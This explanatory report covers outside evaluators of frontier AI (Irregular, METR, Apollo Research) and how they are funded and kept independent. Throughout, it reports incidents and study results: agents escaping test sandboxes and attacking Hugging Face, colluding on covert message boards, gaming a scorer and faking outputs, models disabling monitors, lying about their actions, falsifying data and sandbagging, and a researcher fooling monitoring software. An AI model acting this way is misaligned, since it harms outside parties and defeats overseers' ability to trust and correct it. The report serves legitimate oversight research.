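Other organizations besides Irregular have lost control of tests. The Hugging Face break-in began in OpenAI's own test environment, and Britain's AI Security Institute, which does not test for a fee, had its own incident that July. In all of these tests, the testers removed some safeguards from capable models and told them to break into something. Under those conditions, a small mistake in the setup can give a model a route to somebody else's computer. The US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA drew a similar lesson. Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) offers ten voluntary practices for such incidents, and a summary in National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* includes the advice to expect that models will frequently find and exploit misconfigurations.

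Monitoring such tests is also hard, because ordinary security software raises an alarm when it detects an attack, and nearly everything the model does in a cyber test is an attack. Irregular says that the incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually late in the run. Anthropic later scanned about 481 million transcripts and found one more incident, from January, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. Justin Elze of the security consultancy TrustedSec told The Record that this seemed like a problem to solve "before offering your testing services".

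He has a point, because preventing these failures did not require new science. Somebody could have checked before the first run whether the test machines could reach the internet. Anthropic accepts that such a check, on its side or Irregular's, would have helped, and that a prompt with clear limits might have prevented the incidents altogether. Irregular's deadlines of two or three days probably made careful checking less likely, but they serve developers in a hurry to launch, so Irregular should not take all the blame for them.

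The commercial arrangement does explain two parts of the episode, how widely the problem spread and how it was reported. Four competing developers relied on one supplier, so a fault in its environment reached all of them. For that reason, *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) treats the affair as a failure of supplier management more than as four cases of a model breaking out. That reading explains the open connection better than it explains why Opus 4.7 kept going. The Record notes that Britain's institute named the models, counted the incidents and gave the times at which it detected them. Irregular waited for its customers to speak first, as a vendor has an obvious reason to do when its customers are also the subjects of its report, and then gave much less detail.

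There is no sign that this mistake has hurt Irregular commercially, though a supplier in most markets would expect to lose business over it. OpenAI and Anthropic said they would keep working with the company. Nevo told Globes in September that Irregular's work with the leading developers had deepened and that it now had 50 employees. Globes also reported that the company was raising money at a valuation of $1.5 billion, more than three times its valuation a year earlier. The round was not final, and Nevo is not a neutral source on his own company's sales.

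A customer that values hard tests could reasonably decide to help the supplier improve instead of replacing it, since the developers shared some of the fault and few other firms may be able to build such difficult tests. But the people harmed were outsiders who had no contract to cancel, which is a reason not to leave containment to the buyers. Blunt Rochester (2026), a US senator, wrote to Meta two days after its disclosure to demand a time-stamped account, and called for federal standards on testing, containment and disclosure.

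Better contracts would also help. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, a commentary for security professionals, argues that buyers negotiate details such as the targets and the stop conditions but trust the evaluator's infrastructure without checking it. If the vendor discovers a fault three months later, the buyer should be able to find out whether its own runs used the faulty configuration. OpenAI and Anthropic have both promised to check outside test environments more closely. Inspecting an evaluator's systems gives a developer some influence over the evaluator, but the developer can check whether the network is sealed without influencing the questions or the score.

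### Other suppliers, and what makes a test easy to buy

Irregular's speciality is narrow, and other organisations supply different tests. Vals AI, a for-profit company, builds benchmarks that measure how well models perform industry-specific tasks. It grew from eight employees to about 30 during 2026 and announced a $40 million funding round in August, CNBC reported. Gray Swan, a company founded by Carnegie Mellon University researchers, concentrates on safeguards and runs contests in which people try to make models break their rules. For biology tests, developers use the nonprofit SecureBio, whose Virology Capabilities Test was among the outside evaluations of GPT-5.

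These tests have a defined task, such as retrieving a flag or answering a set of virology questions, so a developer and a vendor can agree on the work in advance and both will know whether the vendor has done it. They also produce a numerical score, so the vendor can reuse the test on the next model and the developer can compare the result with its own results.

Scores become less clear-cut as the question gets closer to real harm. To judge whether ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 could help a novice with dangerous biology, OpenAI had a panel of experts try their own scenarios on a helpful-only model and rate how useful its guidance would be. A company can buy that kind of judgement, but it is harder to repeat, and two panels might disagree.

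Capability tests also need little inside information. A cyber tester wants a version of the model with fewer safeguards, a high query limit and perhaps the chain of thought. This is mostly AL1 access, which doesn't include weights, training records or staff interviews. The developer can grant it without revealing much and revoke it when the contract ends.

A vendor can deliver all of this and still miss what matters most about a model, because a count of captured flags does not show whether the model believed its target was real or what it did once it had doubts. Anthropic learned how differently its three models had behaved only by reading the transcripts, months after the first of those tests ran.

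## METR: evaluation paid for by donors

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is an American nonprofit funded mainly by donations, and it doesn't charge developers for assessing their models. Recently it has studied questions that a vendor's score leaves open, such as what a model was trying to do and whether its developer would have noticed.

### From ARC Evals to METR

Beth Barnes, who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, formed METR in 2022, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* It was then called ARC Evals and was part of the Alignment Research Center, headed by Paul Christiano, who had also worked at OpenAI. It left the centre in 2023 and became METR.

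The group first tested frontier models, GPT-4 and Claude, in March 2023. METR later warned against making too much of these tests. *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, its 2024 statement, calls them "informal pilots" or research collaborations, not audits. The team worked under a nondisclosure agreement, so it had no right to share its findings outside the companies. Nobody formally expected the findings to influence the release. OpenAI gave the team several early versions of GPT-4 but did not let it fine-tune them, and the team never had the publicly released version.

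Special access was still scarce in 2024, when METR had six days with o1-preview before its launch. Access has since grown a great deal, but always with the developer's agreement. METR's *Featured Research* marks each past assessment as a partnership or as work with no company involvement, and every assessment of a closed model on the list was a partnership. METR tested models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen without the companies' help, because anyone can download these models.

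METR is best known for estimating the length of tasks that AI agents (models that carry out many steps on their own) can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would need. This work requires little confidential information from AI companies. METR's original study found that the length had doubled about every seven months over six years.

### No fees, but free tokens

METR says it "does not accept compensation" for its risk assessments, which include tests of individual models, reviews of developers' own risk reports, and larger investigations. It also says that companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and a significant amount of free tokens. METR uses these for evaluations, research and engineering, so the tokens support more than the assessment of the company that supplied them.

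METR's *Why donate?* says that METR cannot accept donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. Barnes had earlier written in *ElizabethBarnes’s quick takes* that METR was open to gifts from individual employees, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half of its funding. The stricter rule avoids a conflict of interest, since many of those employees hold shares in companies that METR assesses. As worded, the ban does not cover outside investors in the same companies.

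METR has quickly become much richer. GiveRadar's charity profile, *Model Evaluation and Threat Research*, gives its annual revenue as $14 million. In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised $71 million, about five times that amount, in six months, according to Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026). Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* describes the sum as new commitments and annualises it to $142 million. That figure probably overstates METR's yearly income, because donors often spread a commitment over several years.

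METR's first large grant came in 2024 through the Audacious Project, a funding scheme run by the conference organisation TED, which also supported the research institute RAND. METR's other named funders include the Sijbrandij Foundation, Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation, The Pew Charitable Trusts, Britain's AI Security Institute, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and pooled funds such as those of Longview Philanthropy and Effektiv Spenden. A small part of METR's income comes from the European AI Office, which pays it for technical advice on assessing the risk of losing control of AI.

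### The Frontier Risk Report

METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, examined whether AI agents working inside a developer could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents that runs without any human's knowledge or permission. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR test their most capable internal models with the chain of thought visible, and supplied nonpublic information, such as how their staff used agents.

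METR divided the question into means, motive and opportunity. It tested the agents' abilities on four of its own benchmarks, two others and eight open-ended challenges, which ranged from hacking METR's infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight. One benchmark, MirrorCode, requires an agent to recreate a complex program in another programming language without seeing the original code. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes agents completing MirrorCode tasks that would take people weeks. The agents were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an adversary.

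METR assessed agents' motives by collecting incidents from published reports, companies' private accounts and its own tests. It rated each incident by how far the agent knowingly went beyond what the user wanted and how much the agent did to hide this. On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish, or to appear to have finished. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had done something egregious to gain long-term power. It gave little weight to staged demonstrations of misalignment, which is sensible because such results depend heavily on the staging.

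For the test of opportunity, a METR researcher spent weeks working inside Anthropic, playing the part of a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the company's monitoring software with modest effort. METR still drew a fairly reassuring conclusion, because the researcher could plan in private, whereas the most advanced models have to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems. Monitoring software with access to the researcher's notes would have detected the plan almost immediately.

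METR concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small rogue deployment. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one going if the company seriously tried to shut it down. METR expected sturdier rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

The reassuring half of this depends partly on things METR could not check. It had the companies' statements that they had not deliberately trained their models' reasoning to look legible, and such training could make the reasoning a less reliable guide to what a model is doing. METR describes only one case of a researcher attacking a company's monitors from the inside, at Anthropic. For the other three companies, it seems to have relied mostly on what they told it about their monitoring. Readers also can't tell what nonpublic evidence a company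 declined to let METR use, because each company received a private report and could then approve which of that evidence was used, according to METR's summary as reposted in backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*.

The report also covered only February and March. OpenAI later revealed that its agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May, the month METR published. A single assessment could not have caught this, and METR argues for repeating company-wide assessments at regular intervals. Participation is voluntary, however, and the advocacy group Secure AI Now uses the findings in *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* to argue that Congress should require outside evaluation.

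### Six days at OpenAI

METR's next large project was a study of a real incident, the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, to examine how the agents had behaved. The investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood, who worked under contract to METR and now appears on its staff list. They took no payment. OpenAI had planned for them to spend two days on its premises but invited them back twice to fill gaps in the data, for a total of six days.

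OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts with the raw chain of thought and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. The agents had been working on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises in which a model must use a particular software flaw to capture a flag. The ExploitGym paper estimates that 30–40% of the targets cannot be exploited in the intended way. One agent judged that its task could not be solved legitimately. On 8 July, it found a way to leave messages for other agents, although the agents were supposed to be isolated from one another. More than 50 agents were posting within hours, and about 1,200 eventually used this message board.

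Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that the agents needed only about four hours to develop a cheat that worked on every task. They then spent days trying to make their cheating look legitimate, because they had read about the benchmark and wrongly expected the automatic scorer to reject a flag obtained by cheating. Some deliberately ended their own runs to give the others information about the scorer. The attack on Hugging Face, which about 700 agents joined, grew out of this effort. The most common reason for the attack in their chains of thought was that they wanted to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it.

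That motive changes what developers should worry about. Developers can stop an agent from stealing answers by guarding them better, but these agents already had a way to produce the flags and attacked another company anyway.

The investigators also found faked command outputs in more than 7% of the transcripts. The fakes they saw were small, obvious tests of the technique. Agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people rather than the scorer.

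### What the investigators could not check

OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered, which Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives as 7 to 13 July. Nearly all the data came from that week. The agreement limited the work to the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration. It excluded the earlier message boards in training, the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the damage and OpenAI's own response. OpenAI says agents took over part of its evaluation infrastructure on 19 July. The technology company noze points out in its summary, *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, that nobody independent had investigated that episode.

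The investigators also could not query the main model involved, an unreleased one they called the "highly-persistent internal model". OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model and that its own researchers could not use it either. That may have been a prudent response to the break-in, but it ruled out the obvious experiments, such as testing whether the model would still join in if given a solvable task or a clearer warning.

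The team of three relied most heavily on AI. They could not read over a thousand very long transcripts in six days, so they delegated much of the analysis to agents they described in their report as "often-unreliable". They mostly used GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the incident and accounted for roughly 5% of the activity. They wrote that they could not rule out that it had lied in some of its analysis.

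In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository, under a harmless-looking description. The AI analyst failed to make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators had a second AI analyst check the case, it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because other agents on the message board had approved the change. The investigators saw no evidence that either analyst had misled them on purpose, but a second analyst is a poor check on the first if both have the same bias.

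The positive findings are therefore stronger than the negative ones, because people can read the quoted passages from the messages and OpenAI had no reason to exaggerate them. The finding that agents rarely tried to deceive people is less certain, because it depends on AI analysts having recognised deception wherever it occurred.

OpenAI could also redact nonpublic information. The investigators stated at the top of the report that, except where they noted otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. In the LessWrong forum discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, one reader argued that nobody should call a report produced on such terms independent, because OpenAI could withdraw access, stop providing free tokens or decline to invite METR next time. Another reader said METR had estimated that the tokens it used, all provided at OpenAI's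 expense, would cost about $400,000 at ordinary prices. The first reader describes OpenAI's power fairly, but the objection is a less convincing reason to discount this report, which was hardly favourable to OpenAI and acknowledged where its evidence was weak.

### METR's proposals for better assessments

Shortly after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, METR proposed a standard way to handle such incidents, described in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Companies would systematically log agents' misbehaviour and choose the most serious cases for deeper study. Investigators would then ask what "motives" lay behind the behaviour and how training and deployment had produced them. Ideally, independent researchers would do this work, or at least review it.

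The August investigation met only half of that standard. METR could study why the agents acted as they did in the moment, but not how their training had made them so persistent. Answering the second question would be more useful for preventing another incident, but it is also more likely to require a company's secrets, because an investigator would need training records, earlier checkpoints and a working copy of the model.

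In October 2026, METR also proposed general terms for assessments. It asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access, according to a Reuters report in NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. These terms matter especially for judging a model's alignment, because the evaluator has to know how the developer trained the model and what staff noticed during training. Private interviews would let employees contradict the official account without a manager in the room. Openness about redactions would help readers judge how much to lower their confidence in the assessment.

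Deeper access would make METR a more tempting target for thieves. METR sorts confidential material into six levels and restricts the most sensitive to small groups (METR, *How we protect confidential information*, 2026). In May 2026 attackers used AI agents to probe its systems for weaknesses and tried to phish its staff. METR (2026) thought they might be after access to frontier models. Around the same time, METR accidentally exposed a way to query one of its databases through a public website. It deserves credit for disclosing this, but a developer could reasonably ask for proof of better security before sharing anything more sensitive.

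### Is METR too close to Anthropic?

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested METR as a suitable team to work inside AI companies with the access of an employee. Critics soon attacked METR's independence. The most widely read was the blogger Kevin Bass, whose post on X drew nearly 5 million views. He argued that Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder who invested in Anthropic, indirectly pays for METR. Bass said Moskovitz's Anthropic shares help fund two philanthropic organisations, Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving, which in turn support METR.

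The public evidence for this chain is incomplete. *Forbes* reported that Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, had moved an Anthropic stake into a nonprofit vehicle that it did not name. Moskovitz says the shares are entirely in their foundation and bring him no personal benefit. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, says the shares did not go to his organisation. Good Ventures' latest available tax filing doesn't name Anthropic, but it groups private investments into broad categories, so the omission is only weak evidence that Good Ventures held no stake. Protos, which reported all this, did not verify Bass's claims.

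METR's donor list names neither Good Ventures nor Coefficient Giving. This weakens Bass's case but doesn't settle it, because the list ends with "many others" and includes pooled funds whose original donors METR doesn't identify. The disclosures show that METR takes no money directly from Anthropic, but they don't rule out money from people who would gain if Anthropic did well. METR could answer much of the criticism by publishing the size of each large gift and asking its pooled funds where their money came from.

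Even if the money did come from Anthropic's investors, it is unclear which way it would bias METR's work. Several of METR's main funders have links to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has spent heavily on studying the dangers of AI. Such donors might prefer an alarming report to a reassuring one. Critics worried about bias therefore have reason to check METR's work for exaggeration as well as leniency.

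Personal ties are easier to document. METR's staff include former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The Blaze's *Anthropic entrusts its AI oversight to globalist cronies* (2026), a hostile article in a conservative outlet, cites a *New York Post* report that Christiano once shared a house with Amodei. Amodei's sister Daniela is married to Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Coefficient Giving and now works at Anthropic. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees.

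METR answers such criticism mainly through its policies. It refuses fees, bans gifts from companies' employees, and promises to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and disclose the rest in each report. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, praises this candour but finds it insufficient. He argues that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally have to step aside, and that by the same standard METR would probably have to withdraw from assessing Anthropic. The comparison is good, though there are many more accounting firms to choose a replacement from.

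Gyges also objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. This seems more serious than the argument about donors, because it would be true even if METR had no financial conflicts of interest. Anthropic has since given up some control. In October it gave six METR employees nearly the same access as its own risk staff and said that it could not veto their findings, only require narrow redactions. But it granted that access voluntarily, and no law stops it from ending the arrangement.

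He also complains that METR is too small for the job. Barnes has said that METR struggles to hire enough researchers despite its new funding. METR lists 25 technical staff besides its leaders on its website, and has worked with companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon.

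## Apollo Research: deception research done with the company under test

Apollo Research, which specialises in deceptive behaviour, asks for fees from the companies it assesses, whereas METR refuses them. Apollo also does joint research with some of those companies, especially OpenAI, and sells software that guards against the behaviour it studies. A developer that hires Apollo to run tests may not get an answer. Twice in 2026, Apollo reported that its tests of a new model could not support a conclusion.

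### How a deception test works

A deception test puts a model in a situation where deceiving people would help it reach a goal. In *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming*, a talk on Apollo's 2024 experiments, Meinke names three things a model needs to scheme: a goal, an understanding of its situation, and the ability to conclude that deception would serve the goal. The tester gives the model a goal that conflicts with what the developer wants, then leaves it an opportunity to act in secret, such as by switching off a monitor or altering data. Given such an opportunity, Claude 3 Opus disabled a monitoring system. The tester may also ask the model afterwards what it did. OpenAI's o1 lied about its actions in more than 85% of cases, a rate that is hard to explain as a mistake.

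The tester then runs two versions of the scenario, one with a prompt that strongly urges the model to pursue its goal and one without that urging. A model that schemes without being urged has shown some inclination to scheme, not just the ability. Apollo Research found that more capable models schemed more on average in both versions, but results varied widely between tasks, and some of the more capable models schemed less than weaker ones on particular tasks. A single scenario is therefore weak evidence of a model's general tendencies.

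A model that deletes the wrong file may have misread its instructions, and its chain of thought helps to separate intent from error. Evaluators can also change one detail of the setting and see whether the behavior changes. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which Apollo gave Astra a simulated research task on model welfare, the question of whether AI systems have interests that people should protect. Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. Apollo then ran the task 20,000 more times with prompts that explained how inaccurate data would harm welfare, and found no false labels, compared with about 34 expected at the original rate. The falsification therefore seems to have depended on what the model thought the labels would do, which points to a motive rather than carelessness. When asked follow-up questions, Astra sometimes repeated the false claims to a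 human or withheld a correction.

### Why a clean result may mean little

Apollo Research's *Science of Scheming* warns that a sufficiently capable schemer would pass its evaluations. Models often recognise that they are being evaluated. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that GPT-5 reasoned about how its work would be graded in 48% of samples and showed that it knew it was in an alignment test in 14%. Apollo could not rule out that GPT-5 behaved better in the tests than it would elsewhere. GPT-5 took fewer covert actions where it voiced more awareness, but Apollo traced this pattern to differences between the test environments, so these results don't prove that awareness improved the model's behaviour. The experiment with o3's reasoning provides better evidence, because adding or removing remarks about a test changed how often the model acted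 covertly. Because a model may also suspect that it is being tested without saying so, Apollo wants access to activations as well as text.

More realistic tests are another remedy. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, simulated work inside an AI company in scenarios that the models could not reliably tell from real use. OpenAI replayed 54,218 real coding tasks from its own staff and had Astra complete the last step. Another model, given pairs of transcripts and told to pick the real one, chose Astra's simulated transcript 42.6% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Stated suspicion of being tested still appeared in 9.6% of Astra's runs, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic. An outsider could not have built this test without OpenAI's records, so testers who want realism have a strong reason to work with the developer.

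### The anti-scheming study

The largest joint project so far tested whether training could make a model scheme less. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes the study, which used covert actions as a proxy for scheming. A model acts covertly when it deliberately withholds or distorts task-relevant information. Covert actions are easier to observe than hidden goals, though a model can take them without having a long-term plan. The researchers found covert actions in o3, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.

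They then trained versions of o3 and o4-mini with deliberative alignment, a method that teaches a model to read a set of principles and reason about them before it acts. The principles forbade covert actions and strategic deception, and required the model to report violations by others. If it could not comply, it had to refuse the task and say so openly. OpenAI hoped that teaching a model reasons to be honest would generalise better than punishing each lie, which on its own might teach the model to lie more carefully.

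The test set consisted of 26 evaluations with more than 180 environments. Researchers who had not created the training environments built the test environments using different methods, so that the models could not succeed by remembering familiar cases.

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Covert actions, o3 | 13% | 0.4% |
| Covert actions, o4-mini | 8.7% | 0.3% |
| Deception in ordinary chats | 31.4% | 14.2% |

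Covert actions fell roughly thirtyfold, but deception in the chats only halved. ChatGPT users have more reason to care about the halving, because OpenAI drew the chats from an internal test that represents real use, including cases where ChatGPT falsely claims to have finished a task. The two results do not contradict each other, since the tests use different methods, but OpenAI does not fully understand the gap.

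Rare but serious failures remained after training. The Decoder reports that in another experiment, the researchers implanted a secret goal of sabotaging a hypothetical "GPT-5", and that alignment training then suppressed the goal but could not fully erase it.

Evaluation awareness makes the thirtyfold figure hard to interpret. The trained models talked more about being tested, so some of the improvement may disappear when a model believes that its work is real. Awareness also rose during ordinary capabilities training, without any anti-scheming training. The study shows convincingly that the training changed the models' behaviour in tests, but not how much of the change came from greater honesty and how much from getting better at recognising when their honesty was being tested.

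### Results from 2026

Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists the company's assessments of new models. The table adds Astra, which came later.

| Model | Apollo's main finding |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex (February) | Near-perfect scores on tests of the ability to sabotage AI research, above human baselines |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February) | No formal assessment |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking (March) | Low rates of covert deception, sandbagging and sabotage |
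| GPT-5.5 (April) | No evidence of substantially higher risk than in earlier models |
| Muse Spark, from Meta (May) | The highest rate of evaluation awareness Apollo had seen |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | No evidence of substantially higher risk than in comparison models |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | Little misbehaviour, but no substantial evidence of alignment or misalignment |

Several of these verdicts compare a model with its predecessor. Finding that a model is "no riskier than the last model" helps a developer decide whether to release it, but this is reassuring only as far as the last model was safe, and a slow rise in risk could pass every comparison. The finding also covers only the scenarios tested. In Apollo's model-welfare task, GPT-5.6 Sol falsified labels in 36 of 100 runs, two months after its fairly mild report.

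Apollo gave no verdict on Claude Opus 4.6, and lack of time was only part of the reason. Preliminary tests found no egregious misalignment, but the model voiced so much awareness of being tested that this was weak evidence, according to a passage quoted in gentic.news' *The Hidden Challenge of AI Evaluation*. Anthropic released the model on schedule despite Apollo's warning. *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*, a post on the forum LessWrong, complains that everyone treated this as a non-event when it should have been an alarm. The complaint is fair, although Apollo did what an honest evaluator should do.

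With Astra, Apollo did publish numbers but warned readers not to rely on them. It had three days for testing, and had high-volume access with a visible chain of thought on only two of them. Verbalized awareness of being tested appeared in 41.1% of Astra's samples, compared with 27.7% of GPT-5.5's at the same reasoning setting, and rose to 50.6% at Astra's maximum setting. Although Apollo is OpenAI's closest research partner on scheming, it could not make this comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol, the more recent predecessor, because it had no access to that model's chain of thought.

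Reading the chain of thought may also become less effective. OpenAI tested whether its models could follow rules about how they wrote their reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters. In passages of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed the rules 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide complex reasoning inside unrelated text, so the method is still of some use on hard problems. But Astra's reasoning was shorter and less likely to contain incriminating evidence, and the 2025 study relied on reading and trusting such reasoning.

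### From nonprofit to company

Apollo announced itself in May 2023 with eight researchers and engineers. Rethink Priorities, a nonprofit research group, was its fiscal sponsor, meaning that it held Apollo's funds and let Apollo operate under its legal status instead of as a separate charity. Apollo had some starter funding and was seeking another $1.4 million to cover its first year. Luthien, another AI safety organisation that has changed its legal form, names Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, among Apollo's funders.

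Apollo earned some money from contracts early on. It reported that Britain's AI Security Institute paid it to develop deception evaluations and that it consulted for AI companies. It continued to struggle to raise donations, and in December 2024 it still wanted recurring seven-figure commitments from philanthropists. Apollo Research (2024) said fundraising took up a lot of its leaders' time.

In January 2026, Apollo Research became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. It explained that demand for its work was growing and that a nonprofit would struggle to meet it at scale (Apollo Research, 2026). The venture capital firm 50Y led a first round of investment, joined by Juniper Ventures, Macroscopic Ventures and several others. The announcement does not give the amount. The new company bought the old project's intellectual property at a price set by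 an outside valuer, and philanthropists still pay for part of its governance work and research.

Apollo reserved the third and sixth seats on its board for "mission directors", who must be independent of the company and its funders and may put its mission above other considerations. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, took the first of these seats. The board had three seats at the time, so the other two directors could outvote him.

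Apollo generally asks the companies it works for to pay a fair market price. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that a healthy evaluation industry has to pay evaluators fairly. Apollo refuses fees that depend on the outcome, as well as grants and investments from companies it evaluates. It also removes anyone with a financial interest in a developer from that developer's evaluation. It publishes no figures for its fees, so outsiders cannot tell how much of its income comes from any one client. OpenAI may be a large source, since 12 of the 16 entries in Apollo's list of assessments up to July 2026 concern OpenAI's models. The list may be incomplete, because Apollo Research's *About Apollo* claims evaluations for "all major labs" in 2025.

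Apollo's product, Watcher, monitors coding agents. One part blocks or redirects an agent's dangerous actions as they happen, and another analyses past sessions. Apollo says in *Reducing the risk of misaligned AI* that Watcher processes trillions of tokens a month for customers that include multinational companies. The page also includes praise for Apollo from OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba and OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki. The praise may be well earned, but an auditor would not normally advertise with compliments from executives at a company it audits.

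### Partner and judge

One argument for working so closely with developers is that outside tests can miss scheming. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) argues that a finished model that schemes can escape detection if it chooses its moments well and nobody can follow its reasoning. Earlier in training, the same model might have been clumsier or more open about its aims, so an evaluator who studied saved checkpoints could catch it then. Training data could also show whether the developer had been rewarding the behaviour. Apollo is very uncertain whether scheming would appear in this order, but thinks it likely.

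Only a developer can supply that material, and it has little reason to share it with outsiders who have no proven method. But outsiders need the material to develop one. Joint research can get around this problem. Apollo suggests starting with an old training run, or with only the data between two neighbouring checkpoints that behave differently. The 2025 study shows the value of joint research, because nobody could have discovered that awareness rises during OpenAI's training without access to that training. The collaboration continued with *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026), written by one researcher from each company, and then with Apollo Research's four-month pilot inside OpenAI.

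In the same study, OpenAI led most of the model training, but Apollo built training environments and then led the evaluations, so it was judging a treatment it had helped to make. Different researchers built the test environments, which reduced the risk of bias, but both teams had access to the training and test data. Apollo's published rules bar people with a financial interest from an evaluation but do not mention people who have worked on a joint project with the developer. A researcher who has spent months on a method may want it to work even if they own no shares in the developer.

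Apollo has commercial incentives both to keep OpenAI happy and to alarm companies that might buy Watcher, so it could be biased in either direction. Its record shows little sign of flattery. It advised Anthropic against deploying an early version of Claude Opus 4, which had tried to write self-propagating worms and had fabricated legal documents. It also stressed the awareness problem in its most successful study, although the thirtyfold improvement would have been better publicity. However, outsiders see this record only through reports that developers have allowed to appear. For example, Apollo had Anthropic's permission to publish a later comparison that included Opus 4.

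The benefits of collaboration seem to justify it for research into how scheming arises and how to prevent it. They are a weaker reason for making Apollo the only evaluator of a model whose training it helped design. A second evaluator could rerun the important tests with its own scenarios, which would cost far less than repeating the whole study.

### What a contract can specify

A contract for deception research can specify the model version, the access, the number of days, the price and a set of tests. In the simplest arrangement Apollo proposes, the evaluator sends its tests to the developer, which runs them on its own checkpoints and returns the transcripts. This is nearly as easy to commission as a cyber test. Apollo prefers to query the checkpoints itself so it can follow up on anything odd, but neither side can list those experiments in advance.

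The choice of tests also determines much of the result. *Scheming evals mislead in both directions*, another LessWrong post, describes a project in which one automatic detector reported a strong signal that did not exist, while a second flagged nothing when a model responded openly to a harmful situation. The researchers found both errors only by reading transcripts by hand. A vendor that delivered either detector's score would have met its contract but misinformed its client. Substituting simpler tests carries a similar risk, since Apollo found that its tests for the component skills of scheming were of limited use in predicting results on its full scheming tests.

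Deeper work is even harder to define. Apollo expects that evaluators and developers will have to work together to invent methods for inspecting training data. It also wants to review how developers respond to bad behaviour during training, because repeatedly training the behaviour away may teach a model to hide it. Nobody yet knows how much of such training a developer can safely do, so there is no standard to write into a contract.

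A sensible contract would pay for time and access, and would accept "we could not tell" as completed work. It should also specify what the developer must do after such a result, since otherwise an evaluator's honesty about its limits has no consequences for the developer. For instance, Anthropic could have agreed beforehand that if Apollo's assessment of Opus 4.6 was inconclusive, it would give Apollo more time or publicly state its reasons for going ahead.

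Apollo's priorities have moved towards the open-ended work. Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) ranks evaluations second to research on how scheming arises, because tests of today's models cannot show what the next generation will do. Studies of training runs have a practical appeal for developers because they can proceed alongside training without delaying a launch, but Apollo doubts that developers will want them for their own benefit. Companies already look for faults that spoil a product, and they know their own systems better than any outsider. Outside evaluators are needed mostly for faults that developers have less commercial reason to find. Regulation could make the studies compulsory, but Apollo does not expect that to happen in time.

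## Interpretability: Goodfire, in-house teams and open models

Goodfire sells interpretability research. In November 2026, OpenAI agreed to let it do work that is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. This is roughly the arrangement Apollo doubted developers would want, in which outsiders study their training runs for the developers' own benefit. Much interpretability research needs no vendor, because the large developers have their own teams and anyone can experiment on models with public weights.

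### How the research works

A common method is to record a model's activations, split them into parts that people can label, and change one part to see whether the model behaves differently.

A language model turns each token into a long list of numbers and updates that list layer by layer. In Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, the list has 8,192 values at each of 80 layers. Researchers run the model on text chosen to bring out the behaviour they care about, such as matched honest and dishonest answers, and save the values at one or more layers. The files get large quickly:

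1,000,000 tokens × 8,192 values × 2 bytes ≈ 16.4 GB for one layer

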